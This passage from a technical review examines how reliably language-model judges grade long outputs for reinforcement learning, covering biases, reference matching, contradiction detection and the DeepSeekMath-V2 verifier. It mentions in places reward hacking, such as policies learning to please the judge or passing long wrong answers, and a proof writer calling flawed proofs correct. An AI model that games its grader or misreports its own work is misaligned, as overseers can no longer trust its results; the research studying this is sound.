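| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 69.2% | 36.7% |

The models did much worse when scoring answers separately because they often gave the best answer and a worse one the same score. Scalar reward models rarely produce ties because their scores have many decimal places. One with only 3 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 74.9%. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels for every task except mathematical reasoning, so the results partly measure agreement with those two models rather than with people.

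A drawback of pointwise judging for GRPO is that a judge may give equal scores to answers it could have told apart in a direct comparison.

### Does length itself make judging harder?

Chen and colleagues sorted the outputs for each task into four equal groups by length and tracked the accuracy of four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell with length on the 640 reports, the surveys and the reasoning task. It peaked in the second-shortest group on the Chinese reports. It didn't fall on creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

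Long answers usually differ from short ones in more than length, so Huang and colleagues controlled for other differences by generating answers to the same 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They added false statements to one copy of each answer, about one per 1,000 tokens, and matching true statements to the other copy. GPT-4o became less able to tell the copies apart as the answers grew, and did worst when the errors were in the middle. A scalar model from the Skywork family was less affected by length, but was best at detecting errors near the end. Both models date from 2024. Length seems to make a given error harder for some judges to detect, but on real tasks other differences between answers can outweigh this effect.

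One of those differences is how thorough an answer looks. In one LongJudgeBench item, a user asks how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer has about 12,000 tokens on software syntax and general background, but only a few sentences on orientation, the actual question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87. In another case, a user asks about Streamable HTTP, a new communication protocol from Anthropic. The 14,000-token answer mostly describes a different Anthropic feature, and the same judge gave it 8.85 against a human score of 5.37.

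A training judge that rewards breadth in this way would teach the policy to write broad answers that hardly touch the question.

### Many small questions instead of one large one

A more recent test, *DRBench Pro* (November 2026), found much better agreement. Its judge marks each research report against a long list of specific criteria, about 300 per report in the sample that people checked. On 72 reports by six research agents, the resulting scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 to 0.75 with expert assessments. If there were no ties, the judge and the experts would put 85% to 88% of pairs in the same order. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, which is older than most of the judges in LongJudgeBench, so a newer model can't explain the better agreement.

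The detailed criteria probably explain much of the difference. It is easier to decide whether a report covers a named regulation than whether its coverage deserves a 7 or an 8. All three judges in the comparison also agreed better with people when the researchers simplified the marks by merging "partly satisfied" and "not satisfied". But the 72 reports come from only 12 cases, and if the six agents differ widely in quality, their reports are easy to rank. Answers to one prompt from a single policy are usually much more alike, so they are harder to rank.

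### Judging against supplied documents

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, the set of 2,000 answer pairs on which the previous section compared reward models. The documents average about 1,000 tokens and the answers about 100. Judges have to apply four criteria in order: whether an answer rightly or wrongly declines to respond, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They move to the next criterion only if the two answers tie on the earlier ones.

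The best of 20 judges was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, with a consistent accuracy of 55.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.9% and GPT-4o 45.8%. (The reward models in the previous section had a chance level of 50% on these pairs, so their scores are not comparable.) The results for o1 differ sharply by criterion:

| What separates the two answers | o1, consistent accuracy |
|---|---|
| One wrongly declines to answer | 96.0% |
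| One rightly declines to answer | 48.4% |
| Faithfulness, in answers to questions | 84.4% |
| Faithfulness, in summaries | 59.2% |
| Completeness, in answers to questions | 48.4% |
| Completeness, in summaries | 63.7% |
| Conciseness, in answers to questions | 15.3% |
| Conciseness, in summaries | 27.0% |

As a training judge, o1 would have been fairly good at discouraging a model from making things up when answering questions, but poor at encouraging it to admit that the documents don't contain the answer. It did worse than guessing when judging the conciseness of answers. In those pairs, the worse answer was more than twice as long on average, and judges tend to prefer longer answers.

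The judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether six judges that explain their choices had based each correct verdict on the criterion that actually separated the answers. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The problem mostly involved completeness and conciseness. A judge that reaches the right verdict for an irrelevant reason may well fail on another pair in which the irrelevant feature favours the worse answer.

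Voting didn't help much. Panels of three judges rarely beat their best member, and combining ten verdicts from one judge was hardly better than using a single verdict.

It is hard to tell how 2026 models would do on these pairs. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* found that open models with up to 27 billion parameters performed close to chance, but it scored each answer by adding up the log-probabilities the model gave to its tokens, rather than asking the model for a verdict. This method gives longer answers lower totals, which may explain much of the apparent preference for short ones.

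Judges have improved at assessing short answers to questions with a definite right answer. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on pairs of such answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a consistent accuracy of 84.9% in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025). In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench and found that ordinary accuracy rose from 66.7% for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). GPT-5.2's poor results on LongJudgeBench suggest that such gains don't automatically carry over to long reports.

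### Position bias

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. To measure it on long outputs, Chen and colleagues showed judges 263 pairs of creative pieces in both orders. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on the fewest pairs, 10.6%, and GPT-4o-mini on the most, 78.7%. On the medical reviews, the rate ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning to 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

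If a judge picks a different answer when the order of a pair is swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on that pair. Excluding those pairs shows how often each judge was right when it picked the same answer in both orders. The figures below assume that the judges never chose a tie.

| Judge | Accuracy, both orders averaged | Pairs with a stable verdict | Right on those pairs |
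|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 235 | 133 (57%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 100 | 72 (72%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 56 | 31 (55%) |

Kimi-K2.6 was by far the most consistent of the three, but its consistent verdicts were only slightly more accurate than guesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory verdicts on most pairs, but was right on nearly three quarters of the rest. Someone collecting preference pairs for DPO could run DeepSeek-V4-Flash twice on each pair and discard those with contradictory verdicts, which would leave a smaller but much more accurate set. The same filter would improve Kimi-K2.6's labels very little.

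### Length bias

*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues found almost none in the 21 recent judges they tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat replies. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was at most about 0.01. They used a single prompt for comparing pairs, and warn that other prompts and tasks may give different results.

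*CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) supports the same conclusion. When the longer response was less likely to be correct, an ordinary generative judge chose it less often (34% instead of 56%), and so did a scalar reward model (8% instead of 48%). Both therefore seem to have followed correctness more than length. However, the chemistry report above suggests that judges can still mistake length for substance in long outputs.

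Judges that score longer answers higher aren't always biased, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that nine judges from 2023 and 2024 gave longer answers higher scores, but that the link practically disappeared after controlling for human scores of the same answers. People had also rated the longer answers higher. Tests of length bias therefore need pairs in which the extra text adds nothing, like the conciseness pairs in ContextualJudgeBench.

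### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is the tendency of a judge to overrate its own answers. A judge that scores its own answers highest may simply write the best ones. To separate the two, Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three people score each one, and used the same nine models as judges. They then fitted a formula that, leaving out some adjustments, has this form:

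judge's score = baseline + *b* × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

The number *b* measures how closely the judge follows human opinion. The bonuses measure the differences in the judge's scores that remain when humans rate two answers as equally good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave themselves a positive bonus, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own company. Llama 3 8B gave itself a negative bonus. The bonuses were only around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.9 and 1, but this was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

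In GRPO, a fixed bonus of this kind would cancel out, because one policy writes all the answers in a group. The bonus matters more when preference pairs mix answers from different models, or when a held-out judge compares a newly trained model with a rival company's model. The formula doesn't measure a judge's preference for answers that sound like its own, which could still skew GRPO's rewards because some answers in a group will sound more like the judge's than others.

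### Repeatable but wrong

Developers often check a judge by running it twice on the same items, but Norman and colleagues show that a highly repeatable judge can still be biased. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. In their study, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B had both the highest repeatability, 0.992 out of a maximum of 1, and the largest position bias. It chose its favoured position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and chose its favoured position 62.5% of the time.

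They also argue that raw agreement flatters judges, and recommend *Cohen's kappa*, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 84.8% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49. That correction alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, and at that rate 84.8% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. However, the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If it does, much of the gap comes from judges picking a winner in pairs that people called a tie.

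Another quick check is to show the judge the same answer twice and see whether it declares a tie, but a judge that often declares ties will do well on this check and miss real differences. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tried it in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* with two Qwen models on 102 tasks, and neither model ever preferred one copy to the other. Yet with a strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, against 82% with a neutral prompt. In a separate test on 485 tasks, another Qwen model passed overall but chose correctly on only 58 of 154 tasks about following precise instructions.

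Judges can also change their scores for reasons unrelated to quality. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, released software that rewrites an answer without changing its meaning and checks whether the score changes. They tested it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. On most of their benchmarks, the judges did worst when only the layout changed, such as through added blank lines or indentation. Scores from 1 to 6 for student essays were less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. After paraphrasing, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of ten essays, but this is a very small sample and many of the changes may have been small. On average, the judges' essay scores were within half a point of the expected ones, though even that difference can matter in GRPO when the answers in a group are similar.

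A judge's results on one test are also a poor guide to its results on another. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. To find out whether a judge suits a particular training task, a developer probably needs experts to label answers to that task from the policy the judge will grade.

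## Can a judge tell whether the final answer is correct?

The LongJudgeBench results showed that a judge is much better at telling whether a final answer is correct when it is given a reference answer, because it then only has to check whether two short texts mean the same thing. Otherwise, it has to recall or derive the answer itself.

### Matching an answer to a reference

Matching suits long documents because the judge compares only a few words, even when the policy has to search 64,000 tokens for the answer. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with GRPO on 14,069 questions of this kind, drawn from eight datasets.

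For six of the datasets, an ordinary program computes the reward as the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the policy's final answer. The other two datasets, which contain 43% of the questions, use a judge. In CrossEntity, the policy compares several people or things on a property that no document states directly, such as which of several basketball players won their first championship at the youngest age. In LongMath, the policy solves a hard mathematics problem that a language model has rewritten as a story. The story is split into at least five pieces and scattered through irrelevant text.

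Counting how many of the reference answer's words appear in the response fails for both document questions and LongMath. Suppose the documents describe four bridges, the question asks which had the shortest life, and the reference answer is "Mill Bridge". A policy that lists all four bridges gets full marks without picking one. On LongMath, the same method can mark a correct answer wrong, because a policy that writes 3.5 gets nothing if the reference is 7/2.

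The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, is told to ignore punctuation, capitalization, spacing and any reasoning before the final answer, and to accept any answer that matches the reference in meaning. For example, it should accept "Yes, because..." when the reference is "Yes". The judge replies with only a 1 or 0, which is used as the reward.

Training raised the average score of all three models on seven long-document tests. Three of the tests, LongBench-v2, LongReason and GraphWalks, use rule-based grading. The other four use DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, and two of those also use string matching. The gains for each group, in points, are below.

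| Model | Average before | Average after | Gain on tests graded by rule | Gain on tests graded with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.4 | 60.6 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 61.8 | 68.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

The gains on the rule-graded tests are better evidence, because the judge that supplied rewards in training did not grade them. Most of these gains come from LongBench-v2 and from LongReason, whose format inspired LongMath, while GraphWalks scores barely changed. The largest model gained much more on the tests that its training judge also graded than on the rule-graded ones. That could mean it learned to write answers that the judge scores highly, or that the training suited those tests better.

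It is also hard to tell how much the judge contributed. In a shorter run on LongMath alone, where every reward came from the judge, the smallest model's average score rose from 53.4 to 56.9. Training on only the retrieval datasets, which need no judge, raised the score to 55.8. Xu and colleagues did not compare a judge with a rule on the same questions.

### The errors of rules and of judges

*CompassVerifier* (2025) points out that exact string matching fails because models can phrase a right answer in many ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics are almost never wrong when they accept an answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Results also depend on software settings. Four configurations of common mathematics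 checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

Language models handle paraphrase better than rule-based checkers, but they tend to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. But one reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

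Accepting wrong answers does the most damage when the questions are hard. Suppose a policy gets 25 of 100 answers right. At the MATH-500 rates, the language model would reward 21 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewarded answers would be wrong. The rule-based checker would reward 22 right answers and no wrong ones.

Length may make this worse. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 10,000 factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. They warn that less capable judges may pass very long wrong answers, which leads to reward hacking. This is an observation from practice, and they give no figures for it. A partial remedy is to give the judge less to read. When testing reasoning models, they had the judge grade only the closing summary of each reply.

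Precise instructions also help. The judge's template comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. If a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the template counts "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect, so a policy can't get credit by listing extra candidates. The rules for CrossEntity don't cover such lists, although the lists were the reason for using a judge there.

### Judging without a reference

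Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. This produced 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

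In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing when they saw two answers in both orders and had to pick the correct one each time. Judges have since become much better at this test (see the previous section).

Judges' recent scores on JudgeBench probably overstate how well they would do in training. One of the two answers in each JudgeBench pair is always right, but all eight answers in a GRPO group may be wrong. JudgeBench's wrong answers also come from a 2024 model, and a stronger policy's mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of questions, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

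### Does it help to see the reasoning?

A judge without a reference might do better if it could read how the policy reached its answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with ten judges and 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. The judges saw the question and answer, either alone or with the policy's reasoning. Without reasoning first, the judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

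The figures below show the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted as certainly correct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real searches.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, reasoning hidden | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
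| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted far more wrong answers when it saw any reasoning. The stronger judges resisted Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and two of them used it to catch more errors. But DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all four, probably because it is more fluent and better organised even when wrong.

Some of the apparent improvement by strong judges is only greater strictness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning, its agreement with the known answers rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but the share of right answers that it failed to accept rose from 9% to 44%. Since 77% of the answers were wrong, a judge that accepted nothing would have agreed with the known answers 77% of the time. On easy questions, the apparent improvement comes from leniency instead. Qwen3-8B gets 94% right on GSM8K, a set of school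 mathematics problems, and showing its reasoning there raised the weak judge's agreement from 75.2% to 94.6% because the judge then accepted 99% of answers. On a harder set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, showing the reasoning lowered the weak judge's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, about topics such as the Earth's orbit and the freezing point of water, without changing the final answers. When the sentences came at the start, the share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. When they came at the end, GPT-4o accepted 39.2%. Making the inserted sentences false had no consistent further effect. The judges therefore seem to have relied heavily on whether the reasoning read smoothly.

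Newer judges, or judges that reason before giving a verdict, may be harder to mislead. A developer who doubts the judge can hide the policy's preliminary reasoning from it, but this doesn't help with a long report, because the argument is part of the answer.

### Why a two-way reward teaches guessing

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reinforce bad behavior if its grades are poorly converted into rewards. The SimpleQA template has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Mao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the other two grades, so a model got no more reward for admitting it didn't know than for answering incorrectly.

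Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards. The two-way reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is the same under both:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

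When the probability *p* of being correct is 10%, answering earns −0.8 on average. Abstaining earns −1 under the two-way reward, so even this unlikely guess is better. Under the three-way reward, abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only when *p* is above 50%.

GRPO preserves this difference. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-way reward gives them all −1, so the group provides no training signal. With the three-way reward, an abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so training reinforces it.

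Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with both rewards on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied search results with each question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but halved the number of wrong answers. The result was similar with three judge models grading the test, so it doesn't depend on any one judge.

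Developers can also choose how cautious the policy should be. If the reward for abstaining is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above (1 + *a*) ÷ 2. Setting *a* to −0.5 lowers the threshold to 25%, and setting it to 0.5 raises it to 75%. Wei and colleagues tried both values. At −0.5, the policy abstained on 15.4% of questions and answered 26.9% incorrectly. At 0.5, it abstained on 33.7% of questions and answered 15.8% incorrectly.

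The judge's errors also shift the threshold. With a rule-based checker instead of the judge, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The checker probably rejected so many correct answers for their wording that abstaining earned more reward on average than answering. A lenient judge lowers the threshold. At the MATH-500 error rates given earlier, it would fall from 50% to about 33%. If a judge accepts more than half of wrong answers, as most judges in the reasoning study did with DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

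### What a correct final answer leaves untested

All of these rewards depend on only a few words of the response. The answer about the town bridge would still earn full marks despite its faulty inference, and so would a 3,000-word response full of invented claims if it ended with the right year.

A model's final answers can improve without better reasoning. Wei and colleagues also had the reasoning behind each reply scored. Before training, the scores averaged 92% for right answers, 12.1% for wrong ones, 0% for abstentions and 50.2% overall. Training with the three-way reward raised the overall average to 56.6%. But the new mix of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would have raised it to 54.4% even if the average for each group had stayed the same. The reasoning behind a typical right answer may therefore have improved very little.

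Adding a reward for reasoning hasn't worked well as a remedy so far. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of combining it with the reward for the final answer. One raised the reasoning score to 59.1%, but the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell slightly, from 37.2 to 36.1 points. The other two lowered the reasoning score.

*Beyond Reward Engineering* reports a similarly disappointing result with long documents. The average test score was 56.3 when DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an extra reward for reasoning that was coherent and used the retrieved information correctly, compared with 57.6 without that reward. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's scores were noisy because nobody had marked the relevant evidence for it. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Some tasks still require grading the reasoning. A mathematical proof, for example, has no final answer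 to match, so the judge has to check the steps.

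## Can a judge find errors of logic in a long argument?

A judge that grades a proof, a legal opinion or a policy report has to check the argument, which can fail in three ways. The argument can contain an *invalid step*, such as inferring that a bridge was open for more than fifty years when the dates given establish only forty. It can contain a *contradiction*, such as two different closing dates for the bridge. Or it can end in an *unsupported conclusion*, as when a 6,000-word report shows that traffic on the bridge fell after the ferry cut its fares, then declares that the ferry caused the bridge to close. Every sentence before that conclusion may be sound, but the evidence doesn't establish the cause.

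Each kind of fault requires a different search. To find an invalid step, the judge reads each inference next to the statements it relies on, which may be pages away. To find a contradiction, the judge has to compare passages with one another, because the two conflicting passages each look fine alone. A report with 300 statements has 44,850 pairs to compare, and doubling its length roughly quadruples that number. To find an unsupported conclusion, the judge asks what evidence the conclusion needs and checks whether the report provides it. Often the argument lacks something, such as any attempt to rule out other causes of the closure.

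A single grade for the whole text, such as LongReward's logicality score, requires the judge to do all three searches at once. Most sentences in a flawed argument are sound, so one bad step hardly changes the overall impression. Fluent writing makes errors even harder to find, and the judges that Tu and colleagues tested seemed to rely heavily on whether the reasoning read smoothly.

The judge's instructions also matter. A judge prompt in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines a response as logically inconsistent if its parts are incompatible or its conclusion conflicts with its own premises, calculations or reasoning. The definition excludes factual errors. The conclusion about the ferry goes further than the evidence but doesn't conflict with anything in the report, so a judge using this prompt would probably accept it.

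### How many planted contradictions do judges find?

Researchers often plant contradictions in a text so they know what a judge should find. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors in timelines, characters, settings, facts and style. Their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, first picks out passages that might conflict, using a separate prompt for each kind of error. It then compares the passages in pairs and quotes the evidence for each contradiction it reports.

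The judge found 55% of the planted errors, and 88% of its reports matched a planted error. Some of the other 12% may be real contradictions that nobody planted. Two professional web novelists found only 17% of the planted errors, but they checked about 100 stories a day for a dollar per story, so more careful readers might do much better.

Distance alone doesn't seem to stop a recent judge from finding contradictions. In a test in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120 planted contradictions, even when the conflicting statements were about 101,000 words apart. The planted statements were conspicuous, though, and a judge might still miss a contradiction that takes some inference. For example, a mayor might cross a bridge on election day, and a later chapter might date the election to 1952, when the bridge didn't exist.

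Judges find far fewer contradictions when looking for them is only part of the task. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made 1,164 altered copies of 257 AI research papers, each with one planted contradiction. Automated reviewers then wrote ordinary peer reviews of the copies. To measure the severity of each contradiction, the researchers used a model to map how the paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on one another, then counted the links between the altered point and the nearest main claim.

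The table shows how often the reviews mentioned the contradiction. All three reviewers used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The staged reviewer outlines the paper, studies it in detail, and then writes the review. The last column counts the contradiction as mentioned if at least one of four reviews mentions it.

| What the contradiction affects | One plain review | One staged review | Four staged reviews |
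|---|---|---|---|
| A main claim | 35% | 61% | 73% |
| A point one link away | 23% | 32% | 47% |
| A point two links away | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| A point four links away | 7% | 13% | 21% |
| All contradictions | 16% | 28% | 41% |

Reading in stages and reading repeatedly both helped, but four reviews together still missed more than half of the contradictions. The true detection rates are probably a little higher, because the model that checked the reviews overlooked about one in eight correct mentions. Used as a judge in training, such a reviewer would often penalise a contradicted main claim but miss most contradicted details.

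Real errors were harder to find. Teo and colleagues also ran the staged reviewer on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn, mostly in mathematics and physics. In 26% of them, it raised a concern similar to the authors' reason for withdrawing the paper. The rate fell from 32% for papers of up to 10 pages to 14% for those of 21 to 30 pages.

Finding a contradiction seems harder than recognising one. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found 13 contradictions in biomedical papers. Given the full papers, the models found only one of the 13, although GPT-5 also found five that the evaluator had missed. Given only the relevant sections, the models found 12 of the 13 between them.

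### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes a sound paper as one whose method produces its results, whose results support its conclusions, and whose conclusions support its main finding. Dycke and Gurevych had a model break one of these links at a time in nearly 150 AI papers. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause or removed a condition from a finding. Others added a result that the experiments never produced, or weakened a result without changing the conclusion. In one paper, the claim that a model outperformed certain earlier methods was changed to say that it outperformed "all existing models".

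Dycke and Gurevych then compared automatic reviews of the original and altered papers. The edits had no significant effect on the reviews' overall score, tone or attention to soundness. This is a serious failing for a training judge, because training doesn't reward the policy for sound logic if breaking the logic leaves the score unchanged.

Later reviewers did somewhat better. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several on 115 of these altered papers, and the best one mentioned the planted fault in 27% of them. Some reviewers' working notes mentioned faults that their final reviews left out, so a judge may notice more faults than it reports.

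In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with more than 100,000 annotated instances from medicine, law and academic review. The labels mark violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, groundedness, bias and fairness, helpfulness, and harmlessness. Leading judges struggled to identify subtle reasoning errors in long contexts. Zhao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a judge, Judge-R1, that searches over several turns before giving a verdict. It consistently outperformed single-turn judges across fields and principles. Some of that advantage may come from the extra searching, since repeated reading also helped the reviewers Teo and colleagues tested.

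### DeepSeekMath-V2: a judge that lists faults

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a logic judge as the reward for a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The judge, called a *verifier*, reads a problem and a proof, without a reference proof, and lists the faults it finds. It then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap.

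To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The verifier's reward was:

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

Format is 1 if the reply contains a list of faults and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If a verifier gives a proof 0.5 and the expert gave it 0, the verifier gets a reward of 0.5.

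This reward doesn't depend on whether the listed faults are real. Suppose a proof's only error is in line 12, and the expert scores the proof 0.5. A verifier that wrongly lists a fault in line 3 but also scores the proof 0.5 gets the full reward, so training reinforces the invented fault along with the correct score. Invented faults matter because Shao and colleagues also use the fault lists to revise proofs and label new training data.

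Their solution was a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. It learned this from analyses that mathematicians had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward became:

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of the analysis

The terms are multiplied, so an analysis with a quality of 0 gets no reward, even if the score is right. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while its scores remained just as accurate.

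The meta-verifier measured this improvement and also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. Expert grades of the final analyses would be better evidence. The meta-verifier mainly discourages the verifier from inventing faults. If the verifier misses a real fault and scores the proof too high, the expert's score lowers the reward.

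### Training the proof writer

The policy had to write a proof and then grade it as the verifier would. When simply prompted to do this, it tended to call its proofs correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. For replies in the required format, the reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis

The verifier supplies the proof score. Accuracy is one minus the gap between that score and the one the policy gives its own proof. The table assumes that the self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

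| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A wrong proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model reports that it failed and 0 if the model claims that it succeeded. When every proof in a GRPO group is wrong, training therefore reinforces the ones reported as failures. A correct proof receives about four times as much as a reported failure, so the reward does little to encourage giving up early.

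Shao and colleagues alternated between training the verifier and training the policy with GRPO. As the policy improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labels. To produce them without experts, they ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check the reported faults. A proof got the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided that the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with that score. If no run found a real fault, the proof got a 1. This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. But if every run misses the same kind of error, the process will label flawed proofs as correct and train the verifier to accept them.

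Mathematicians graded the final contest proofs, so those results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from China's 2024 olympiad, with partial credit on another. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90.

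The model needed a lot of computation to achieve this, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each 64 times, and revising the best for up to 16 rounds. Verification therefore helped during the contests as well as in training, and the results don't separate the two effects. They also don't include a comparison with a policy trained without the meta-verifier. But when the model failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof, which is the honesty the reward was meant to encourage.

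### Step labels from a proof checker

AI systems now solve long-standing open problems, and few mathematicians can label their proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) got labels from Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. They asked Anthropic models, mostly Claude Sonnet 5, to prove theorems, writing each step in both ordinary prose and Lean's language. The models never saw Lean's output, so they couldn't correct their mistakes.

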